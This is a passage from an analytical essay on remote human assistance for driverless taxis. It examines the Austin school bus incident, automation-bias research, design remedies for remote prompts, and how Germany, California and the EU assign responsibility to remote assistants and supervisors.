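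Growth can also use up the agent time saved. Herger reports that Waymo plans to increase its fleet fivefold. The same number of agents could keep up only if each car needed a fifth as much of their time. Waymo told Senator Markey that requests don't grow in proportion to miles driven, so it may need fewer than five times as many agents. But a bigger fleet also means more cars in the same place during the next power failure.

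### Work outside the queue

Fan-out counts only the people who answer the machines. Cars also need people to charge, repair and clean them, and to fetch them when they can't continue. Waymo's letter describes its remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. Even a quick remote check can create work at a depot, where someone has to clean the car if the agent sees that it's dirty.

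*Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) introduces an interview with a contractor who worked at Waymo's San Francisco depots. The article is hostile to the company, and one worker's account can't show how many people do this work. But cleaning up after passengers is part of running a taxi, and a driverless car can't do it.

SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymos at least 63 times during the power failure. If each retrieval took 45 minutes including travel, they took about 47 hours in total, enough time to answer 5,670 questions at 30 seconds each. The retrievals may have taken much longer because so much of the city's traffic was stopped.

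People outside Waymo did some of this work. The company said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, but Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told the hearing that city responders had moved many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance". SFCTA says Waymo and city officials both think the company relies too much on emergency workers to move its cars. At the hearing, supervisors and the company discussed paying outside workers, such as DoorDash couriers, to help stalled cars.

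Field work is also harder to share between cities. An agent in the Philippines can answer a question from Phoenix and then one from San Francisco, but a person who retrieves cars has to be nearby. After the July fireworks, some of the stranded Waymos ran out of power and needed a tow truck. A company should therefore estimate how many field staff it needs in each city separately, and plan for a night when many cars there need them at once.

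## Why do people give wrong answers to narrow questions?

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

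The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The day was clear, and the bus had its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The Waymo was in the left eastbound lane of an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Before the assistant replied, three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it, and a fourth went by on the Waymo's right. Another car followed the Waymo past the bus, bringing the total to six vehicles, none of which hit anyone.

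The preliminary account does not cover what the assistant could see, how long they looked or whether they could have answered "cannot tell". The board was still investigating the school bus incidents in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Nobody outside the investigation knows why this person said "No", but the case shows what happens when a car acts on a wrong answer.

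### The software had its own error

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before this, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car would stop for a school bus, then move off to clear the way because its software wrongly determined that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The report attributes this decision to the software and mentions no remote assistant.

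Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of the way. It filed the recall in December. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The violations continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In a letter in the files of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after that message. In one of those five, a student was still in the road. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The safety board later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

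On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). However, the faulty software was on the road for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Allowing for school holidays, the weekly rate could have fallen by about three-quarters and half the incidents would still have come after the fix. The regulator has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't work out the rate. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March.

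The software fix was supposed to make the car stop and stay stopped, and in the January case it did, until a person gave the car a false fact. That case is therefore not simple proof that the fix failed. The public record links a wrong answer to only one of the later incidents, so assistants shouldn't be blamed for all of them. The two errors need different remedies, because correcting how a car predicts traffic won't prevent a wrong "No", and retraining assistants won't stop a car from moving off without asking.

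Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks how anyone can trust a company's word that a fault is fixed after what seem to be two failed fixes. The assistant's answer, which the board published after he wrote, makes his question harder. This car would have passed a simulation that gave it correct answers. To find the fault, a tester would have to ask real assistants the question, with the pictures and time they normally get, and see what the car does with their mistakes.

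### The car could check for a collision but not for the truth

Waymo designs its cars to reject unsafe advice, and that protection may have worked as intended on East Oltorf Street. If no child was in front of the car, the lane was clear and the path was safe in the sense the software could test.

Drivers have to stop for a school bus because a child may run into the road. By the time the sensors detect the child, braking may not prevent a collision, and it didn't in Santa Monica eleven days later. According to the recall report, cars passing a stopped bus still had all their sensors working to detect and avoid people. That reduces the danger, but drivers must still stop by law.

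The car had little to check the "No" itself against, because it had asked about something it could not settle on its own. In the letters that Interiano and others wrote to Senator Markey, Zoox says its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". A car can use its sensors to check whether guidance presents a safety risk, but it can check whether guidance conflicts with reality only when it has already established the facts, and then it has little need to ask.

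### How much should one "No" count for?

But the car had some evidence that the bus was loading. The car had stopped, which suggests that its software gave some weight to that possibility. A school bus standing still shortly before eight on a Monday morning in term time is also probably picking somebody up. A careful design would combine this evidence with the person's answer instead of letting the answer replace it.

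Suppose assistants get this question wrong 3% of the time, whichever answer is right. In the table, each "No" multiplies the odds that the bus is loading by 0.03/0.97, following Bayes' rule. The figures are invented.

| Chance the bus is loading, before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 75% | 9% |

If the car estimated a 90% chance that children were boarding, its estimate should stay above 20% even after a fairly reliable person says they are not.

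Whether the car should drive on also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind a parked one, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1%. No single "No" in the table lowers the chance that far. Two together barely do, and only if the car started at 50%.

A "Yes" only keeps the car where it is, so a designer could reasonably let the car act on one "Yes" but require more than one "No".

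However, a car that never accepts "No" will wait indefinitely for a bus that has broken down or parked for the day, and impatient drivers behind the car may swerve around it. The car can avoid this by giving a "No" more weight as time passes. Picking up children usually takes a minute or two, so if the bus hasn't moved after ten minutes and nobody has come near it, it probably isn't loading. On the public facts, the car should have waited longer, especially since it was empty and wasn't delaying a passenger.

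### The question decides where people look

The Austin prompt combined two judgements, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could have meant that either was false, or that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The assistant may also have looked for flashing lights and paid no attention to the stop arms. This is speculation about one person, but experiments provide good evidence that a narrow task makes people miss things in plain sight.

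In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists didn't report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were good at finding nodules, but nobody had asked them whether anything else looked strange.

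A robot's question can have the same effect. If a car at a rolling road block asks whether to pass on the left or the right, the operator will study the gaps and may never ask whether the car should pass at all.

Wording can also change what people report about things they saw. In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. The students estimated about 40 mph on average when the question used the verb "smashed", and about 32 mph when it used "contacted". A prompt such as "Is the road clear now?" may nudge an operator in a similar way, because "now" suggests that something has just changed.

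People can also answer wrongly because the picture leaves something out. Three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, and each could have briefly blocked the view of the stop arms. The view also depended on where the Waymo stopped. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes it as stopped behind the bus, but the safety board says it was on the opposite side of the road, facing the bus. The front and driver's side of the bus should have been visible from there, at least between passing cars.

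The assistant may also have taken other drivers going past as a sign that the bus was not loading. Four had passed by the time the assistant replied. Someone who had watched the bus pull up and its arms swing out would have seen those drivers as breaking the law, but someone who joined late might have seen only ordinary traffic passing a yellow bus. Waymo's assistants return to a general pool after every answer, so the person who gets a car's next question may know nothing about the last one.

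### Speed is easier to measure than accuracy

Waymo judges its assistants on "correctness and handling time". Motional looks at whether the agent resolved the request and how long it took. Both companies have good reason to care about time, because a waiting car may be blocking a road. But a computer can time every answer, while a person has to review an answer to find out whether it was right, and Waymo's team leads review a sample.

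Assistants can get much more feedback on their speed than on their accuracy. Suppose that an assistant answers 500 questions in a shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and that reviewers check one answer in 100. On average, the assistant makes a mistake every second shift, but the reviewers find one only every 200 shifts, which is roughly once a year. The assistant gets feedback on speed every day.

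Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This should make assistants careful, but it could make them slower to report a mistake that no reviewer has seen.

Some evidence suggests that what a company holds people accountable for affects how well they check. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors with a computer aid when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. The participants were students doing a simulated flying task, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room.

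### Going along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of looking for oneself. The same three researchers had measured it a year earlier in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. All the students knew that the gauges were always right.

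When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct information.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

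Automation bias is a poor explanation for what happened in Austin. The car had stopped, and its prompt raised the possibility of a school bus with active signals, so an assistant who simply went along with the car would have said "Yes". Automation bias is still a danger whenever a car proposes a plan and asks a person to approve it.

### When the answer is nearly always the same

Another explanation fits the Austin answer better, though nobody has confirmed it. Waymo's cars sometimes ask as an extra precaution. If they ask about many yellow buses that turn out to be parked, "No" will usually be right, and assistants may come to expect it.

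People miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of checking luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. This result undermines the assumption of a fixed 3% error rate in the table above. An assistant could answer 99% of questions correctly and still miss a third of the buses that are loading children.

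Habit can also lead people to answer "yes" wrongly when "yes" is the usual answer. The best public figures come from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a person's computer, often asking permission first. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts.

Users could reach a 93% approval rate through either careful or careless judgement. If 7% of the commands were harmful, users who refused exactly those would have perfect judgement, while users who refused 7% at random would approve 93% of the harmful ones. To distinguish these cases, a company has to know how often people approve commands they should have refused.

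Other figures suggest that many users get tired of approving. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be sensible for software, where a person can often undo a bad edit, but nobody can undo driving past a bus while a child is crossing.

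### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the question. The car in Austin could have asked the assistant to choose between "school bus with red lights or a stop arm out", "school bus with neither", "not a school bus" and "cannot tell". The assistant would have to look for the stop arm to choose between the first two, and a negative answer would show whether the assistant saw a school bus without signals or no school bus at all. Four options take longer to read than one question, perhaps by a couple of seconds. Shuffling their order would discourage people from clicking the same spot every time, but would slow them down a little more.

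The software should not preselect an answer. In an online experiment on organ donation, *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein found that 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when the form had no default. Remote assistance is a very different setting, but removing a default adds only one click. The car still needs a rule for when nobody answers, and it can keep that rule without preselecting an answer.

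A machine that has a plan can show the person the scene first and let them form a view before it reveals the plan. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. People were less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion with these designs than when they simply saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. The extra seconds are probably worthwhile when a car asks about a school bus, but not about a stray cone. A person who commits to a wrong first impression may also reject a correct plan.

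A second answer is worth getting when a mistake would be dangerous and only one of the possible answers could cause harm. This can take little extra work. In the earlier example of 3,000 cars that each ask one question an hour, getting a second answer to 2% of the questions would mean 60 more answers an hour. At 30 seconds each, they would take up half of one person's time. The software can send the question to both people at once, so the car waits only for the slower answer and stays where it is if they disagree.

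The two people do have to answer separately. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two pilots fell for a computer's errors about as often as pilots working alone. If both people see the same blurred image, they may also make the same mistake, and then the last column of the table is much too optimistic. Giving the second person a view from a different camera or a few seconds of earlier video would be better.

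Companies can also mix in test questions with known answers. Airport security does this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. These tests measure how often people miss the rare dangerous case, and they let people see such cases more often. In later work on the luggage task, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people catch more targets afterwards, when targets were rare.

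Measuring one assistant's accuracy takes many tests, because someone who gets 100 right in a row could still have a true error rate of about 3%. Assistants may also learn to recognise recycled scenes. Every test takes time away from real cars, so the software should suspend testing when the queue grows. Zoox says it regularly tests its assistants, and Waymo uses recordings of real events in training. Neither company has published how often its assistants answer wrongly.

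The person should be able to reject the question. Buttons for "show me the last 20 seconds", "other cameras" and "keep the car stopped" would let an assistant act on a suspicion without proving it. If the situation is still unclear, a more senior colleague could take over. These options make some interactions several times longer, and they work only if the company doesn't penalise assistants for using them or rush them into answering before they could watch the video.

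Sometimes a company can avoid the question. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests less drastic measures, such as using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Waymo would lose some efficiency on some of its busiest streets, but no assistant in another state would have to judge through a camera whether a bus's stop arm is out.

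### Is the person only a rubber stamp?

Critics of human oversight think remedies like these don't address the main problem. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them, so their presence makes systems seem legitimate when they may not be. A narrow question seems especially open to this criticism because the machine chooses what to ask, what to show and which answers to offer, and the person only clicks on one.

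The usual alternative is to have someone watch the whole time, which has also failed badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone. The machine had not narrowed anything for her. She had the full view, the full history and the controls, but she had no prompt to look up at the right moment, which a question at least provides.

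The critics are more persuasive when a person is asked to approve a plan than when a person is asked for a fact. Approval adds nothing unless the person would notice a bad plan, and studies of automation bias suggest that they often wouldn't. But a person who identifies a stop arm gives the car information it lacks. The assistant in Austin did more than approve a plan, since their answer decided what the car did. The problem was that the design relied too heavily on one unverified click.

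Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it. The same test would suit a company that relies on remote assistants. If the people who approve a car's plans catch nine out of ten bad ones in tests seeded with bad plans, the prompt is worth the interruption. If they catch one in ten, the designer should stop counting the prompt as a safeguard and put a fixed limit in the software instead, such as never passing a school bus while its stop arm is out.

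## Who is responsible when a person supplied only the answer?

When a remote assistant gives a wrong answer and a car acts on it, the assistant, the software and the company all contributed to the result. If the assistant counts as a driver, the police can look for an individual to fine, and the state can decide who is fit for the job. If the assistant is only an adviser, responsibility stays with the car, and the law has to name a company because nobody can fine a car.

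### Driver or adviser?

Six of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey describe the person who helps the car as an adviser. In the letters from Interiano and others, Nuro calls its software "the only driver and operator of the vehicle", and Waymo says an agent provides "a piece of data or advice" that the car can use or reject. Tesla, however, says that when a car requests help, the company's operators are "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" and may change the car's path.

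Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that remote assistants are drivers in a real sense. He was responding to a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, where Waymo said that a remote answer is just one additional input to the car. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also one input to a computer, and the person pressing it is driving. His main example is an assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light. Reading the light is part of a driver's job, so the assistant is doing some of the driving.

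The pedal comparison shows that "one input" is a weak defence, but not that every decisive input counts as driving. A road worker who turns a sign from "stop" to "slow" also determines whether a car moves, but nobody calls the worker its driver. If a passenger says the road is clear and the driver pulls out, the driver is still responsible.

Koopman also suggests that a car asking for help drops to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds. At that level the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road, ready to brake at any moment, which describes a remote assistant poorly. Koopman's stronger point is that a car cannot be legally responsible for anything. When the assistant makes a mistake, there may be nobody to blame, whereas the passenger's mistake still leaves a human driver who can be held responsible.

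Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, thinks remote assistance is closer to air traffic control than to driving. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the work less serious. Controllers need certificates, and their employers record what they tell pilots.

### A fact, an approval and a drawn path

Suppose a car asks a remote assistant whether a traffic light is green. If the car's cameras can read the light, the answer is advice, because the car can detect a mistake. If they can't, the assistant has in effect decided that the car may go, as Koopman says. But as the companies say, the car still chooses its speed and watches for pedestrians. The assistant should be responsible for reading the picture carefully, but not for a cyclist outside the picture.

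Approval fits Koopman's description more closely, because the car stays where it is until somebody says yes. But the person didn't make the plan and can judge it only from what the car shows them. They share the blame if they approve a plan that sends the car the wrong way up a clearly marked one-way street, but not if a plan fails because the car miscalculated its own turning circle.

A person who draws a path for the car has planned the manoeuvre, so "adviser" understates their role. The car can reject a path that would cause a collision, but it may not detect that a path is illegal. Someone who draws a path through a closed lane has made a driver's mistake, even though the car did the steering.

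Neither label works for all three, so it is more useful to find out who made each decision and whether they had the information and time to make it well.

### Germany's technical supervisor

German law avoids the choice by creating a third role. Since 2021, according to the law firm Luther, it has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas without anyone who counts as the driver, but a natural person must act as technical supervisor. As the advisory firm Rödl & Partner describes the planned role, the supervisor can approve or specify manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle plans and carries out all the driving itself.

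Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car first enters its safe waiting state. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. Under section 1f, the supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it by and it would not endanger traffic, so a supervisor who cannot tell may not approve it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car has to refuse it. The supervisor can also order a stop, which should be in as safe a place as possible according to the *Beschlussempfehlung*, a Bundestag committee's recommendation on the law.

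The supervisor isn't a driver, but never touching the wheel isn't enough to explain why. In cars where a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over, whoever activates the automated system and uses it to control the car counts as the driver under the Act, even if they don't steer by hand. The provision appears in Haufe's *§§ 1*.

Most of the responsibility falls on the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that a private owner could hardly meet the keeper's duties, so Germany's autonomous driving law seems intended for businesses. A keeper is liable for harm the vehicle causes even if nobody was careless. The supervisor can be liable too, and a 2026 research paper for the Bundestag treats the supervisor as a new kind of liable party.

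A separate regulation, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, covers the duties of manufacturers, keepers and supervisors in more detail. The original 2022 version required supervisors to have a driving licence, training from the manufacturer and a technical qualification such as an engineering degree.

### California's two roles

California finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers much as SAE International does, so performing even part of the driving task in real time counts as remote driving. The department adopted this wording after companies objected to an earlier version, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

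The wording of the rules gives Koopman some support, because it counts recognising objects, classifying them and planning manoeuvres as parts of the driving task. An assistant who identifies a school bus or draws a path seems to do one of these things, and so might count as a remote driver. The department probably didn't intend this, since it would leave remote assistants with very little to do, and the department's own examples of remote driving are braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear.

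Remote drivers and remote assistants face very different requirements. A remote driver needs a permit from the California DMV and must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured someone. A drink-driving conviction in the past ten years also rules a person out. A remote assistant needs only a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. Companies must assess fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. The same rules apply once a company moves from testing to regular service.

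The rules set no length for an assistant's training, which takes about 60 days at Motional. They also don't require anyone to work in the United States. The department told a legislative committee that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

In California, if a driverless car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company has to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car could have injured someone. The California State Assembly notes that the notice carries no set penalty.

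The notice applies to violations in autonomous mode, and Koopman says a car that asks for help isn't really in that mode. If a court agreed with him, a company might argue that the notice did not apply while its car was following an assistant's answer. Calling the assistant a driver could then make it harder to hold the company responsible.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a person

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight but does not specify who is in control. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the risk requires, the person must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The person should also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with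 the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules. Future versions of those rules will only have to take the Act's requirements into account.

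A person who only answers questions would probably not satisfy Article 14 in a system that needs monitoring. Waymo's agents, for example, can't notice a fault in a car that hasn't sent a request. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces, the article usually requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Getting a second, separate answer to a car's question when a mistake would be most dangerous is the same safeguard.

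| | Germany: technical supervisor | California: remote assistant | California: remote driver | EU AI Act: person overseeing a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Technical qualification and manufacturer's training (2022 version) | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of task | Whatever the role needs |
| Licence | Driving licence (2022 version) | Valid driving licence, which may be foreign | Permit, and three years with a driving licence | None |
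| Location | The Road Traffic Act names none | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Records | Approvals and their times, outside commands, network delay | Who is certified for which requests | Who is certified for which tasks, and truck drivers' hours | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |

### The moral crumple zone

Even where the law holds a company responsible, people may still blame the person who answered. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include Air France 447, where public discussion dealt much more with the pilots' errors than with the automation that had left them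 in that position.

Criminal blame can fall on the person supervising a machine rather than the company operating it, as it did after a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone, but a remote assistant has much less control than she did.

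A narrow question could make this kind of blame more likely. The assistant's answer is a single click with a name and a time attached, while many people over several years may have shaped the wording, the camera view and how much the software relies on the answer. Disciplining one person, as Waymo does when it withdraws a certification, is also quicker than redesigning a question. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or processes as a result.

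The person who answered can also draw public attention. After the Austin school bus case, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence, whether the picture was out of date, and why the car followed the answer. The first question probably matters little here, since the assistant worked in Michigan. None of these three questions was about the wording of the prompt.

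A narrow question makes it easier to find out whether it is fair to blame the assistant who answered it. Investigators can't fully recreate the hundreds of small decisions a driver makes, but they can show the same question and pictures to 100 other trained assistants, mixed in with ordinary requests and with the same time limit. If 30 of them give the same wrong answer, the question is probably at fault. If only one does, the original assistant may have been careless.

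This test is possible only if the company has kept the question and the pictures. If it kept only the answer, the assistant will appear responsible, whatever the real cause was.

### What the Senate inquiry found

Senator Markey's office alone ran the 2026 inquiry, and the companies could decline to answer. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies on 3 February and published the results on 31 March.

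The inquiry found that all seven companies use remote assistance. Waymo is the only one with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants have no US driving licence. Motional has a few who can't get one because of a physical disability. Average one-way network delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 milliseconds for data travelling from Motional's cars to its agents. There is no federal standard for acceptable delay.

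Some of the report's conclusions go further than its evidence. A car that can pull over by itself after losing its connection doesn't need a person to stop safely, though it may need one to finish the trip. The report nevertheless argues that such a car must depend on timely help from people. The extra delay for Waymo's overseas agents is tiny compared with the time an agent takes to answer, but the report treats it as a serious concern.

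The refusals are harder to defend. Besides withholding how often their cars ask for help, several companies gave little or no information about mistakes:

- Waymo and May Mobility said that details of incidents involving remote assistance were confidential.
- Tesla's letter skips the question about incidents.
- Aurora responded by repeating that its specialists don't operate the trucks.
- Motional said it had had no crash or near miss to which its agents contributed.

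Aurora and Tesla also gave no figures for network delay. Waymo said its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, although the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet.

Markey (2026) wrote to the federal road safety regulator to ask for an investigation, but accepted that remote assistance is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He was also working on legislation, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

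### The records that would settle it

Investigators need five records to assign responsibility for a wrong answer.

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The question exactly as shown, with the answer options | Whether it was clear, and whether "cannot tell" was available |
| What was on the person's screen | Whether they could have seen the stop arm or the cyclist |
| The time allowed and the time taken | Whether they had a fair chance to look |
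| The answer, including any request for another view | Whether they were careless, or unsure and unable to say so |
| What the machine believed beforehand, how it used the answer and what it checked | Whether it gave one click too much weight |

The second record has to come from the assistant's screen, because the car's cameras may have captured the stop arm clearly while the assistant saw a small or frozen picture.

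The companies' letters suggest that they keep different records. Aurora records each session from the moment a specialist opens the software. May Mobility records its agents' screens but doesn't keep the raw data the car sent the agents. Zoox says it logs everything its assistants enter, and Tesla says it logs all remote actions, but neither letter says whether the company also keeps what the person saw.

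Waymo says it logs every interaction, and in 2025 it had TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audit its remote assistance. The auditors examined training and daily operations and checked whether the work counted as assistance instead of driving. They used the industry consortium's definition, so the audit can't show whether that definition assigns responsibility correctly.

California's section on remote assistants requires none of the five records. The state does require reports when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it, but a car that receives a wrong answer and drives on would not appear in them. Germany requires companies to store the times of approvals and the commands a vehicle receives, which covers part of the fourth and fifth records.

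Someone outside the company also has to be able to see the records. The public knows the exact words of the question in Austin only because federal investigators published them. If a mistake never leads to an investigation, only the company may be able to check whether its assistant or its question was at fault.
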